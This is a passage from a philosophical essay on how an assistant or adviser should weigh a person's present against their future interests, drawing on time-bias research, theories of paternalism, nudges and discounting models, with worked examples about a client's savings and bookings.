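Hare then combines the cases. The father learns that his daughter is in one of two monasteries, one in the far north of Japan and the other in the far south. He flies north and his wife flies south. In the dim light he finds a sleeping figure who may be his daughter. He is better than his wife at calming people before an operation, and she is better at comforting them afterwards. There are four possibilities.

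| | She is here, with her father | She is far away, with her mother |
|---|---|---|
| **She had the worse operation yesterday** | A | B |
| **She will have the milder operation today** | C | D |

1. He prefers B to A. The operation is over in both, and her mother is better at comforting her.
2. He prefers A to C. She is in front of him in both, so he wants the pain to be behind her.
3. He prefers C to D. The operation is still to come in both, and he is better at calming her.
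4. He prefers D to B. She is far away in both, so he wants her to suffer less overall.

Each preference looks harmless on its own, but together they form a circle: he prefers B to A, A to C, C to D, and D to B. If rational people don't have circular preferences, whether he is future-biased about her can't depend on how far away she is.

The father could resolve the puzzle either by being future-biased about his daughter wherever she is or by being neutral about her wherever she is. Hare favours the first, as Sung (2023) explains in *Time Bias and Altruism*. The daughter almost certainly wants her pain to be in the past, and it would be strange if proper concern for her made her father want the opposite. On this view, people are neutral about those who are far away because they fail to imagine what those people are going through now.

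It isn't very strange for concern to conflict with preference. People who care about a smoker often want her to stop when she doesn't want to. It is also unclear which of the daughter's preferences her father should share. Hare himself points out that when they next speak, in two months, both will wish she'd had the milder operation on Thursday. If the father should side with what she wants this morning rather than what she will want from then on, her present preferences must have priority. The argument assumes this without giving an independent reason for it.

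An assistant that adopts a person's future bias can even harm that person. If an assistant acted each day on the preferences that the patient in the coin-toss example had that day, it would accept both deals for her and leave her with the extra minute of pain.

Still, Hare has found a problem that assistants should worry about. An adviser might recommend patience to clients they know only from paperwork, but indulge those who sit across the desk looking tired. That adviser's concern would vary with distance, much as the father's does, and it is hard to see how distance could justify the difference.

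### Sharing someone's impatience

Sung extends Hare's reasoning to near bias. If caring about people means taking on their preferences, and most people care more about their near future than their distant future, then those who care about them should also give more weight to their near future. She adds that someone who feels no more urgency about another person's present suffering than about a misfortune many years away seems not to have imagined the suffering properly.

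Her own subject is charity. Suppose a person gives their own present well-being a weight of 1 and a stranger's a weight of 0.2, and that their concern for their own future halves every ten years. Their well-being more than about 23 years from now then has a weight below 0.2, so they care more about a benefit to the stranger now than about an equal benefit to themselves that far in the future. Sung concludes that near-biased people ought to give up some of their well-being in the distant future, such as part of a comfortable retirement, to relieve suffering now. She recognises that this holds only if people discount steeply enough, and owe strangers enough concern, for their own future well-being to weigh less than a stranger's present well-being. She also considers the objection that people should be temporally neutral, in which case the duty would rest on a bias they ought to lose.

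For Mina's adviser, only the first step of this argument matters, and it would support spending. But the move from future bias to near bias is bigger than it looks. The father's hope that the operation was on Wednesday doesn't change how much his daughter suffers, whereas Mina loses 3 points of well-being over her life if the adviser acts on her near bias. A friend can share someone's future bias, such as relief that a dental appointment is over, without sharing their near bias, such as a habit of putting appointments off.

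Sung is right that present suffering feels urgent, but near bias isn't needed to explain the urgency. If Mina has a toothache today and will need a new hip in forty years, anyone looking after her should see to the tooth first, because only the tooth needs attention today. They can do so and still think the pain in her hip will matter just as much.

### What people want for others

Hare thinks that people become neutral when they fail to imagine someone else's situation, which is partly a claim about psychology. The psychological facts also matter because several philosophers, including Brink, have assumed that people are future-biased about their own pains but not about other people's, and have taken this difference as a sign that future bias is a distortion.

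The best-known example is Parfit's. An exile hears that his mother faces months of terrible pain before she dies. The next day he hears that she has already been through those months and is dead. Parfit thought he would feel no relief in the exile's place. He thought he would react differently if she were still alive, because she would probably now look back on the ordeal with indifference.

Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson (2008), in *A Wrinkle in Time*, seemed to confirm the assumption that people are neutral about timing when they judge for others. They asked people what would be fair pay for five hours of dull data entry, which some imagined having done a month ago and others imagined doing a month from now. For their own work, participants gave an average of $62.20 if it was in the past and $125.04 if it was in the future, according to Fernandes (2018), in *Is the future more valuable than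 the past?* That is a gap of 101 per cent, though other accounts of the same experiment put it at 60 per cent. The timing made little difference for a stranger's work. But participants also awarded an accident victim 42 per cent more when her suffering lay ahead, so they weren't always neutral about other people. When the same person judged both a past and a future version, the gap disappeared, which suggested to the psychologists that people themselves thought it irrational.

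Greene, Latham and colleagues asked about preferences directly in *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future* (2021) and got a different result. They had 813 people in the United States read about an astronaut halfway through a ten-year voyage. The ship serves bland food every day except one, when it serves either the astronaut's favourite meal or the one they most dislike. The astronaut wakes up unsure whether that day has passed. Some participants imagined being the astronaut, and others read about an astronaut named Freddie. They rated their preference on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher scores meant more future bias. The average was 5.76 for people's own meals and 4.87 for Freddie's. Most people were future-biased in both cases, and the result for Freddie held up in a second sample of 353.

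Their explanation is that participants put themselves in Freddie's position. They knew his name, his job and his tastes in food, whereas people in the 2008 experiment knew only that the worker came from their area. This would fit Hare's idea that neutrality comes from a lack of imagination. It would not fit his idea that distance matters, since an astronaut in deep space is very far away.

Caruso, Latham and Miller tested the explanation in *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?* and found no support for it. Their 834 participants considered a day of drug-induced pain or pleasure that fell either two days ago or two days from now. The patient was the participant, a best friend or a stranger. Half of the participants first pictured a related scene in detail and wrote about it, while the others did sums. Neither the imagining nor the choice of patient made a reliable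 difference to how future-biased people were. In a second experiment, with 856 people, the researchers returned to data entry and found no reliable gap between pay for past and future work, even when the work was the participants' own. They note that Halabi and colleagues (2022) had also failed to reproduce the original result. Close to half of the people they recruited failed attention or comprehension checks, so the remaining samples may be unusual.

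Some of the conflict probably arises because the questions differed. Greene, Latham and colleagues compared a meal yesterday with the same meal tomorrow, so Freddie's bad meal was no worse for being in the past. In Hare's case, the person suffers more pain if it is already over. Wheeler (2016), in *Preference for Past Pain*, tried both kinds of question. In the first, a stranger named Alice had two hours of surgery either yesterday or tomorrow. Of 150 participants, 65 per cent preferred yesterday and only 4 per cent preferred tomorrow. Wheeler then asked 449 people to compare four hours of surgery yesterday with two hours tomorrow.

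| Whose surgery? | Four hours yesterday | Two hours tomorrow | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One's own | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| A friend's | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| A stranger's | 34% | 44% | 22% |

Most participants would accept two extra hours of pain if it meant their own surgery was already over, but only about a third wanted the same for someone else. That share was almost the same for a friend as for a stranger, even though participants felt nearly as connected to the friend as to themselves. This counts against the view that closeness makes people future-biased on another's behalf.

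The answer format also affects the results. *Capacity for Simulation and Mitigation Drives Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Time-Biases* describes a 2021 follow-up in which 341 people considered similar astronaut stories but answered on a slider between yesterday and tomorrow instead of a scale of agreement. On average, people now preferred bad events to be in the future, for Freddie as well as for themselves. The suggested explanation is that the slider made them feel they were choosing when the event would happen, and a future bad event might still turn out less bad.

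It is too simple to say that people are neutral about whether other people's pains are past or future, or that they are as biased about them as they are about their own. Wheeler's comparison is the most useful here, because it varies only whose surgery it is, and having the pain in the past means more pain in total. It suggests that people give more weight to the total amount of pain when they act for others. The slider result, if the explanation is right, points the same way, because an assistant usually has a choice to make and isn't just waiting for news. But all these studies compare attitudes to the past and the future, so they don't show whether people are more patient when they choose for others, which is a question about discounting.

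### When care and authority disagree

Most assistants have reasons from more than one source. Under agency law, for example, agents must follow instructions but also owe their principals loyalty, competence and relevant information. Care for Mina gives her adviser a good case for keeping the money, and the adviser should tell her so.

If Mina has said only "look after my savings", and nothing else suggests that she is in a hurry, the adviser should count her later years equally with her earlier ones. Her instruction doesn't settle how to weigh them, so the adviser has to be guided by care for her. If the adviser knows that she cares more about the near years, it is harder to read the same words as permission to make her wait for the money.

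If she listens to the advice and still says "spend it", concern for her good is a reason to refuse, but her authority over her own savings is a reason to comply. That authority doesn't depend on her being right about prudence, so even a conclusive proof that near bias is irrational wouldn't entitle the adviser to refuse. The adviser would also need a reason to put her good above her authority.

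## Is this the same question as paternalism?

An adviser who refuses to release Mina's savings, because she would be better off keeping them, is being paternalistic. So it is tempting to think that whole-life interests are what paternalists want assistants to serve, and present aims are what everyone else wants them to serve. A definition helps to show why that is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, an act is paternalistic if it meets three conditions:

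1. It interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy.
2. That person has not consented to it.
3. The one who acts does so only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare, or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

None of these conditions refers to time. Force counts as interference, and lying and withholding information can too. An adviser who falsely told Mina that her account was frozen would be acting paternalistically, but one who argued with her for an hour and then made the transfer would not. Interference also seems to depend on what a person has a right to. The entry describes a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves that child's share to a sibling, who is to spend it in the first child's interests. He thinks like a paternalist, but it is hard to say what he has interfered with, because the child had no right to the inheritance, whereas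 Mina has a right to her savings.

A means paternalist corrects how people pursue their ends, while an ends paternalist replaces the ends themselves. The encyclopedia calls these views weak and strong paternalism. If someone is about to jump out of a window because he thinks he will float to the ground, a means paternalist may hold him back. If he is jumping because he thinks spontaneity is important, only an ends paternalist may hold him back. Mina is more like the man who values spontaneity, since she has no false belief to correct. An adviser who overrode her would be replacing her view of how much her old age matters.

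### Four cases

- **The widow.** A woman asks a doctor how her husband died when his car went off a bridge. He died horribly, but the doctor says it was instant. Suppose she is bound to learn the truth at the inquest, and it will hurt more then. The doctor has overridden her wish to know for the sake of her comfort this afternoon.
- **The pension.** A government makes a worker pay into a pension when he would rather have the cash. It overrides his wish for the sake of his later years.
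- **The knee.** A patient asks a physiotherapist to send "some exercises for my knee" and doesn't want to discuss the details. One programme hurts for six weeks and then leaves the knee sound. The other is painless but leaves it stiff for years. Neither would override anything she has asked for, but the physiotherapist still has to weigh six weeks against several years.
- **The saver.** A man tells his adviser to run his finances for the good of his whole life, even when he seems impatient. The adviser does so with his consent. (Whether he can take that consent back later is a question about self-binding directives.)

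The widow's doctor is a paternalist who favours the present, while the saver's adviser gives full weight to the distant future without being a paternalist. So even if we know whether an assistant overrides people, we don't know how it weighs the present against the future.

In one of Parfit's examples, doctors choose an operation for an unconscious patient, so there is no wish to override. He thinks they are right to choose the one that causes the least total suffering, even if all of it falls within one period. Nobody, he says, believes that this is unfair to the patient during that period. One could accept or reject this view about time without having any opinion on paternalism.

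### Is a later self like another person?

The Overcoming Bias blog post *Paternalism can be kind, just not to present-you* points out that a paternalist may just care more about your future self, relative to your present self, than you do. Such a paternalist doesn't have to claim to know what is good for you better than you do, which is the claim critics usually dispute. Mina and her adviser could differ in this way, since they agree on all six numbers.

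If Mina at 75 had a claim of her own against Mina at 25, the two questions would be linked after all. Giving weight to her later years would then be a reason to interfere with her now. Parfit offers an argument of this kind:

1. The psychological connections that give people a reason to care about their future can weaken over the years, and it isn't irrational to care less when they do.
2. So we can't say that every act of great imprudence is irrational. Parfit's example is a boy who starts smoking, knowing and hardly caring that he may suffer greatly for it fifty years later.
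3. Such acts still deserve criticism, so we should call them morally wrong. The boy's future self is in some ways like another person and, like future generations, has "no vote".
4. People may have a right to act irrationally when they harm only themselves, but they have no right to do what is seriously wrong.
5. So others ought to prevent great imprudence, even if this involves coercion.

Parfit suggests two reasons why great imprudence might be wrong. One is that it increases the total amount of suffering, which is bad no matter who suffers. The other is that people might have special obligations to their future selves, much as they have to their children, pupils or clients. He admits that his argument doesn't weaken two familiar objections to paternalism: it is better for people to learn from their own mistakes, and it is harder for others to know that these are mistakes.

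In *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism*, Wilkinson (2023) applies this argument to medicine. In one of his cases, James, who is in his late fifties and in poor health, refuses a COVID-19 vaccine because he believes it contains a microchip. Doctors would usually accept his refusal. Wilkinson then imagines that James has an intellectual disability and can't speak, and that his mother refuses the vaccine for him for the same reason. He thinks the doctors should clearly overrule her. If James's future self is like another person, it is harder to explain why doctors should treat the two cases so differently.

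There are two ways to extend the comparison. Time-neutral paternalism would stop people from doing to themselves, at any time, what it would be wrong to do to others. Identity-relative paternalism, which Wilkinson prefers, applies only where the connections between the present and the future self have weakened. He reasons that the moral case against causing harm stays the same over time, while a person's self-interested reasons fade along with the connections. The person's own judgement therefore carries less weight against the moral case when the harm is far off. On this view, James may refuse the vaccine because the risk he runs is mostly near-term. The case for insisting would be stronger if the vaccine prevented cancer decades later.

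An assistant who followed this principle would defer to Mina's choices about next month but might resist her choices about her seventies. This is an odd reversal of near bias, since the assistant would most protect the years she cares about least.

Wilkinson also limits what anyone may do for the sake of a future self. We wouldn't force a man to give part of his liver to his dying brother, so we can't force major surgery on a patient to protect her future self. He accepts that his view might be more permissive of choices that kill quickly than of choices that leave someone alive but badly harmed, because death leaves no future self to be wronged.

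The liver example is a bigger problem for Mina's adviser than for a doctor. Smoking damages lungs that the boy's future self will need. But if Mina at 75 were someone else, Mina at 25 would be spending her own money instead of giving it to another person, and we don't usually force people to make gifts. To say that she wrongs her later self, we would need Parfit's other suggestion, that she owes her later self something like what parents owe their children. We would also need to show that this duty requires her to provide more than the 3 points of well-being her later self would have anyway. Parfit's claim is about great harm imposed "for no good reason", but Mina gets 4 extra points in her youth.

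The analogy also weakens the argument from compensation, because the more Mina at 75 resembles a third party, the less Mina at 25 is compensated for what she gives up. Parfit says we might likewise deny that benefits to the adult a child will become fully compensate the child for a burden. An adviser can't fully rely on both the claim that Mina will be compensated and the claim that she is harming someone else.

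### Three replies

The obvious reply is that Mina at 75 is the same person as Mina at 25. Saunders, in *Paternalism, with and without identity*, turns this into a dilemma. If the present and future selves are different individuals, interference may be permissible, but it isn't paternalism. If they are the same individual, interference is paternalism, but it can't be justified on the grounds that they are different. Saunders recognises that Wilkinson may be able to escape the dilemma by appealing to Parfit's view that the connections between selves come in degrees.

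Van Oosterum, in *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers*, adds that people can act for several reasons at once. A mother who keeps her adult child from drinking may be acting partly for the child she knows now and partly for the very different person the child would become by drinking. Van Oosterum thinks her act can still count as paternalistic. This seems right, but it only settles what to call the act. If the connections between a person's present and future selves come in degrees, so does the future self's resemblance to a third party. An ordinary 25-year-old saver may not have changed enough by middle age for that resemblance to justify much interference.

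Another reply is that Mina's future selves belong to her, so her consent now covers them too. Van Oosterum asks which Mina owns them. She makes each decision at some particular time, and he sees no reason why an earlier Mina should be able to limit what later ones can do. But somebody has to decide today, and Mina at 25 is the only Mina who can. The adviser isn't Mina at 75 either. Still, van Oosterum's question shows that being the one who decides may not entitle her to do whatever she likes to her later self, just as James's mother can't refuse just any treatment on his behalf.

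The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that an adult's present autonomy outweighs even the adult's probable future good. Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, disagrees and gives the future self a "right to an open present". The present self must preserve the things, such as health, education and an adequate income, that anyone would need to pursue their own principles. So a young athlete may train for a professional career but should also get an education that would allow a different one. Her present self has the same right, so she doesn't have to keep every option open.

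This protects a minimum for later years without giving all years equal weight. Mina can spend the money if a score of 3 means a modest but secure old age, but she probably shouldn't if it means she can't afford heating. Viganò is also describing what people owe to themselves, and showing that an adviser may enforce it would take a further argument.

A third reply is that nobody is entitled to speak for the future self, because nobody knows what that self will want. Schantz, in *Identity-Relative Paternalism is Internally Incoherent*, imagines an oboist with a fatal illness that will soon take away her hearing and dexterity. A drug would let her play longer but shorten her life by some months. If she takes it, she may later wish she had more time with her family, and if she doesn't, she may find her last months joyless without music. Schantz argues that Wilkinson's principle justifies stopping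 her both from taking the drug and from refusing it. Nearly every serious choice could harm some possible future self, so he thinks the principle contradicts itself in nearly all such cases.

The charge of contradiction seems too strong. If the oboist were unconscious and her sister had to choose for her, we would let the sister choose either option, as long as she had thought carefully. So Wilkinson's principle, which permits only what we could justifiably do to protect others, wouldn't allow us to stop the oboist either.

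Schantz's point about ignorance is harder to answer. An adviser can safely predict that a smoker won't want lung cancer at 65, but can be much less sure whether Mina will regret her travels. The argument from future selves therefore works best when the harm is severe and almost anyone would mind it. It gives an adviser little reason to overrule Mina about an ordinary trade-off between good years.

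### Whose ends do nudges serve?

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend a gentler kind of paternalism that uses nudges, which change how choices are presented without removing options or changing their costs much. An employer might enrol staff in a pension automatically and let them leave easily, which raises savings rates because people tend to stick with the default. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein says nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", which sounds like means paternalism.

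Scoccia's *Paternalisms and Nudges* (2018) argues that this description doesn't fit the nudges that Thaler and Sunstein support against smoking and overeating. Their libertarian critics say these habits are often perfectly rational. Scoccia finds this claim hard to judge, but agrees with the critics that the nudgers don't take people's true preferences seriously. He concludes that the only possible defence of these nudges is a "prudential" paternalism, which will often impose on people an end they don't hold.

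Suppose the employer enrols both Mina and a colleague in a savings plan by default. The colleague has been meaning to save for years but never gets round to it, so the default gives him a better means to an end he already has. Mina has thought about it and prefers to spend. If she stays enrolled only because she can't face the opt-out form, the same default has moved her towards an end she rejected.

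Telling people about a nudge may not weaken its effect. The encyclopedia describes a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well after people learned that it had been chosen because defaults are usually effective. Disclosure is still worthwhile because it removes the complaint that somebody is hiding something.

Thaler and Sunstein could reply that Mina's real preferences are the ones she would have without inertia, temptation and other biases. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that people don't have a stable ranking of their options, as behavioural economists have found. If so, Mina may have no settled preference about how much to save, even with her biases removed. The employer would then be partly deciding how much she should save when it chooses the default rate.

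Scoccia's criticism is about whose ends a nudge serves, and it holds even if nudges aren't paternalistic. Many nudges aren't paternalistic by the encyclopedia's definition, because a warning label or an easily changed default hardly interferes with anyone's liberty.

### If an assistant rejects all paternalism

In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge. If we can't warn him, we may stop him to find out whether he knows about the danger, but if he knows and wants to cross, we must let him. An adviser who never forces, deceives or withholds information from clients for their own good might still follow the same rule. Mina's adviser could hold a large transfer until she confirms that she has read the figures, and then send the money.

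Mina's clear instruction settles what the adviser does with the money, but most of the adviser's job comes before she gives one. The adviser has to choose which option to recommend, which costs to mention first and what to put in a draft plan. These choices can favour some years of her life over others without overriding her.

Often the adviser can let her choose, by explaining that the answer depends on how much her later years count and asking which way of counting them she prefers. But if she says "just do whatever you think is sensible", the adviser has to choose. A rule against paternalism won't help the adviser decide, because she has agreed to either way of counting.

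## How far should an assistant discount a user's future?

An adviser whom Mina has told to do whatever seems sensible has to decide how much her later years count. Economists make that decision explicit with a discount function, which gives a weight to a benefit at each distance from today. Write u₀ for the benefit Mina gets now, u₁ for the benefit one period from now, and so on. The value of a plan is then

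V = u₀ + D(1)u₁ + D(2)u₂ + …

where D(t) is the weight on a benefit t periods away. An adviser who accepts temporal neutrality sets every D(t) to 1.

Exponential discounting gives a benefit t periods away a weight of D(t) = δᵗ, where δ is between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a benefit one period away gets a weight of 0.9, one two periods away gets 0.81, and each further period reduces the weight by another 10 per cent. Small annual rates have large effects over a lifetime. Suppose the three periods of Mina's life are 25 years apart. At 1 per cent a year, keeping the money is still better, by 13.9 to 13.2. At 2 per cent, spending it is better, by 11.9 to 11.3. The answer changes at about 1.5 per cent.

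*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* traces how this formula came to be seen as a requirement of reason. Frank Ramsey, who helped to invent it in the 1920s, called discounting "ethically indefensible". Paul Samuelson chose a constant rate in 1937 for simplicity and warned against drawing ethical conclusions from it. In 1955 Robert Strotz proved that only a constant rate guarantees that people who keep re-evaluating their plans will stick to them, and many economists then took constant discounting to be the rational kind. But his proof applies equally to any constant rate, including zero and 10 per cent, so it doesn't establish whether Mina's adviser should use a rate above or below 1.5 per cent.

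### Impatience and allowance for risk

Pure time preference is easy to confuse with an allowance for risk, because the two can produce the same formula. If a benefit has a constant chance h of being lost each year, its expected value after t years is multiplied by (1 − h)ᵗ, which is exponential discounting with δ = 1 − h. So an adviser who learns that Mina discounts at 2 per cent a year should ask why. If she thinks she has a 2 per cent chance of dying each year, she is probably wrong, since the risk is far lower for most people of 25, and the adviser can show her the figures. If she is simply impatient, the figures will not correct her. Mina's scores already allow for an early death, so the adviser should not discount them again for that risk.

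A preference for early payment may not reveal impatience. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) point out in *Present Bias* that discounting applies to when people enjoy things, which need not be when they receive the money if they can borrow and save freely. A client who would rather have £100 today than £110 next year may be perfectly patient but want to pay down a credit card that charges 20 per cent interest.

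### A preference that reverses

People's everyday impatience doesn't fit a constant rate. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine Johnny, who cares 1 per cent more about today than about tomorrow. At a constant rate, he would give a day one year from now a weight of 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026, and so would care almost 40 times as much about today as about that day, which nobody does. Even if he cared only 0.1 per cent more about today than about tomorrow, a day one year from now would have a weight of 0.69. He would also have to care only 0.69 times as much about the eighth year from now as about the seventh, which is hard to believe of anyone.

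Economists therefore often use quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives a benefit now a weight of 1 and a benefit t periods away a weight of βδᵗ. The present-bias factor β reduces the weight of all future benefits by the same proportion, however far away they are. When β is 1, the formula is the same as exponential discounting.

Ruth can take a weekend by the sea now, which would be worth 10 units to her, or wait until next month, when better weather would make it worth 15. Her present-bias factor is 0.6, and she doesn't discount the future in any other way.

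| When an assistant asks her | Earlier weekend | Later weekend | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month ahead | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 15 = 9 | The later one |
| On the day | 10 | 0.6 × 15 = 9 | The earlier one |

Ruth has learned nothing new about either weekend. An assistant that serves her present aims will book the later one when she asks a month ahead, then switch the booking on the day. She would pay any cancellation fee worth less than 1 unit to switch. She would end up with between 9 and 10 units after turning down 15, and would have done better to book the earlier weekend from the start.

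People show the same pattern with unpleasant tasks. In an earlier paper, O'Donoghue and Rabin ask readers to choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They expect virtually everyone to choose the seven hours if asked in February, but most people to put the work off when 1 April arrives.

An assistant shouldn't assume from what someone says on one occasion that they will later change their mind. Many people would take $100 now over $120 in a week, but would wait the extra week if both payments were a year further off. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* notes that this pattern rules out a constant discount rate but isn't a reversal, because both answers come from the same day. If they still want to wait when the year is up, they haven't changed their minds. In the few experiments that asked people again later,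 many of those who did change their minds hadn't shown this pattern earlier.

### Which preference should the assistant act on?

O'Donoghue and Rabin would have the assistant judge Ruth's options by her long-run preference, setting β to 1 and leaving δ unchanged. She has this preference whenever neither weekend is immediate, and it favours waiting, by 15 to 10. They acknowledge that economists haven't agreed on a criterion, but expect this one to be the best single choice.

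The long-run criterion corrects only a bias towards the present, so it can still give the distant future little weight. If Mina halves the value of everything after her youth, the criterion removes the halving, and her adviser should keep the money. If she instead discounts the future at a steady 2 per cent a year, the criterion leaves that rate in place, and her adviser should spend the money. Two clients could therefore make the same choice today but get opposite advice, because one halves the value of everything later and the other discounts it steadily each year.

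The economist Douglas Bernheim thinks many of his colleagues assume, through their choice of words, that the view from a distance should have authority. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, endorse his complaint that "present bias" and "self-control problems" are already value judgements. Bernheim suggests that happiness may lie in living in the moment and that people may over-intellectualise when they plan. He adds that nobody on their deathbed wishes they had spent more time at the office. That example only weakly supports his view, because a deathbed is also a view from a distance. But he is right that planners make mistakes too. Someone who books every weekend for next month may be underrating the pleasure of going now.

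Nor does the reversal itself prove that Ruth has made a mistake. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that people who care about their overall well-being in every future period are bound to be inconsistent over time. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that today I give my overall well-being tomorrow a weight of 0.5, and my overall well-being the day after a weight of 0.25. My well-being tomorrow will include my concern, then, for the following day, again with a weight of 0.5. So a pleasure the day after tomorrow counts today through two routes:

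(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.25 = 0.5

Suppose I always give a future pleasure half the weight of an immediate one, however far off it is. Today I give equal weight to a pleasure tomorrow and a pleasure the day after. Tomorrow I will give the later pleasure only half the weight of the immediate one. My preference will have changed, although I have cared about my future in the same way throughout.

Another approach, the unanimity test, treats each of Ruth's standpoints as a separate self and calls something an improvement only if no self objects. It doesn't settle the case of the weekends, because Ruth a month ahead and Ruth on the day disagree. It can still rule out some kinds of procrastination. Suppose she has a form to fill in that will take 5 units of effort today, 6 tomorrow, and so on up to 10 on the last day. Each day she counts tomorrow's effort at only 0.6 of its full weight, so she puts the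 form off. Economists call her naive about her present bias because she expects to do it tomorrow. She ends up doing it on the last day, when it takes 10 units. Even by today's biased weights, that is worse than doing it now, because 0.6 × 10 is 6, which is more than 5. Her later selves would also rather have had the form out of the way. O'Donoghue and Rabin say that the unanimity test and the long-run criterion often agree, and here an assistant can press her to act today without favouring one standpoint over another.

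If the selves care only about the present and future, as economists have usually assumed, even a plan that saves every pleasure for the last day of life passes the unanimity test, because any change would make the final self worse off.

Bernheim and Antonio Rangel look only at a person's choices and don't divide her into selves. On their view, one option is better for a person than another if she would never choose the second when the first was available. Ruth chooses each weekend in some circumstances, so neither is better for her. If the later weekend were worth more than about 16.7, she would choose it even on the day. At 20, for example, she would value it that day at 0.6 × 20 = 12, which is more than the earlier weekend's 10. An assistant could then call the later weekend better without any theory of her true preferences.

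The required gap widens rapidly with the delay. Imagine a prize a year away that Ruth could cash in during any month, for slightly more than 60 per cent of what she would get by waiting one more month. She would always cash it in. If she foresees this, she discounts the prize by a factor of 0.6 twelve times over, and she might choose 10 units now over a prize of 4,500. The criterion would then give almost no guidance about pensions. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to ignore choices that people make when they misunderstand their options. Ruth's delay over the form would qualify, because she falsely believed she would do it tomorrow, but her choice of weekend involves no such misunderstanding.

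Robert Sugden, another economist, refuses to look for true preferences behind people's choices. He thinks economists should help create arrangements that let people get what they want when they want it, however inconsistent their wants are. Mitrouchev and Buonomo connect this with a "present rule", under which each self is in charge of its own time. An assistant could follow Sugden by keeping both weekends available for as long as possible. This is good advice for someone designing a booking system but less useful to an assistant whom Ruth has asked to pick a weekend, and keeping options open can be expensive.

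Mitrouchev and Buonomo argue that such rules remain arbitrary until we know what makes someone the same person over time. Counting selves doesn't help much either. Ruth prefers the later weekend on most days of the month, but the number of selves with that preference depends on whether we count one self per day or one per hour.

I doubt that any one of these criteria suits every kind of assistant. An assistant that acts out of care for Ruth has good reason to recommend waiting, because 15 is better for her than 10. The long-run criterion reaches the same answer, but the advice rests on her good rather than on the date when she expressed a preference. An assistant that acts on her authority should book the weekend she asks for on the day, if she has made no earlier commitment.

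### Discounting for weaker connections

In his argument about the young smoker, Parfit assumed that people may care less about their future as their psychological connections with it weaken. These connections are direct links between two stages of a life, such as a memory of an experience, an intention the person later carries out, or a lasting trait. Most people have more of these links with themselves next month than with themselves in forty years. Someone who discounts this way cares less about a later stage because fewer links remain, not because it is later.

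This doesn't support Ruth's present bias, since a month will barely change her. Over decades it could matter a good deal, and more for someone of 19 whose character is still forming than for a settled person of 50. The weights needn't decline smoothly, because a religious conversion or a brain injury could cut many links within a few months.

The proposal sets D(t) for Mina to the strength of the connection. Suppose her links with middle age have a strength of 0.8 and her links with old age a strength of 0.5. Keeping the money then scores higher than spending it, by 13.3 to 12.9. If the strengths are 0.7 and 0.4, spending scores higher, by 12.3 to 12. Nobody can measure memories, intentions and traits on a single scale accurately enough to tell these cases apart.

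Whether to discount also depends on which relation matters. Mina at 25 may have few direct links with Mina at 75, but overlapping chains of links will run through all the years between. Parfit called this continuity and thought that it matters too. Someone who bases their concern on continuity has no reason to discount, and Parfit claimed only that a person *may* care less when the direct links, which he called connectedness, weaken.

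Another objection is that the proposal counts against choices that change people for the better. Suppose a degree would give Mina new interests and a more confident character, and make her later life much happier. The more it changed her, the less its benefits would count. Parfit could reply that she now has less reason to care about the person she would become. Even if Mina could coherently say this herself, it would be odd for an adviser to say it on her behalf.

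The problem is clearest with young children. A two-year-old will have very few direct links with herself at 40. Parents who save for her don't save less for that reason, and we would think badly of them if they did. They care about the child, and she is the one who will be 40. If that is the right attitude for a carer, an adviser who acts out of care for Mina shouldn't adopt her connectedness discounting. An adviser who simply inherits her reasons could adopt it, but would still have to consider Parfit's view that great imprudence is morally wrong.

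### Helping people by their own lights

An adviser who promises only to help people get what they themselves want can't easily avoid these problems. Pettigrew (2022) shows why in *Nudging for changing selves*, using an example he credits to Guilhem Lecouteux. A worker pays £140 a month into a pension and will continue to unless someone nudges him to pay £200. Under Thaler and Sunstein's test, the nudge is legitimate if he would judge himself better off for it once he had all the evidence, time to reflect and no irrational ways of thinking.

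Suppose that each extra £60 would bring him 3 units of happiness if he spent it now, and 4.5 units in retirement, thirty years from now. If he discounts at 1 per cent a year, the later benefit is worth about 3.3 units to him now, and he approves of the nudge. If he discounts at 2 per cent, it is worth about 2.5, and he doesn't. He could have full information and make no arithmetic errors at either rate. To apply the test if he discounts at 2 per cent, someone has to decide whether his discounting is an irrational habit, which the test removes, or part of his outlook, which it leaves alone.

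Pettigrew rejects the simple solution of asking him, when he retires, whether he is glad he paid more. By then the sacrifice is over and only the benefit remains, so almost everyone would be glad. The solution would therefore justify nudging anyone into any sacrifice that benefits their future self.

Pettigrew then asks whose theory of rational choice the test should use, the worker's or the nudger's. The answer matters to a means paternalist, because a discount rate isn't clearly a means or an end. I think a steady rate is closer to an end, because it reflects how much someone cares about different parts of their life. An assistant has a better case for correcting a false forecast, such as Ruth's belief that she will do the form tomorrow.

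Even asking the worker may not settle the question. Suppose he has no steady discount rate but, like Ruth, has a present-bias factor of 0.6. If the higher payments start today, he compares 3 with 0.6 × 4.5, which is 2.7, and refuses. If they start next month, he compares 0.6 × 3, which is 1.8, with 2.7 and agrees. An adviser who chooses the start date therefore influences his answer.

Since no adviser can avoid using some discount rate, it is better to state it, even when it is zero.

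### Are people more patient for others?

The studies of past and future pains left open whether people are more patient when they choose for someone else. De Oliveira and Jacobson (2020), in *(Im)patience by Proxy*, tested this with 220 people at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who came to the laboratory in pairs of friends. The researchers chose a dull and pointless task, copying out passages about the Oregon highway commission, and participants divided the work between that day and a session six weeks later. Each minute of work they avoided that day added between half a minute and four minutes to the later session, depending on the question.

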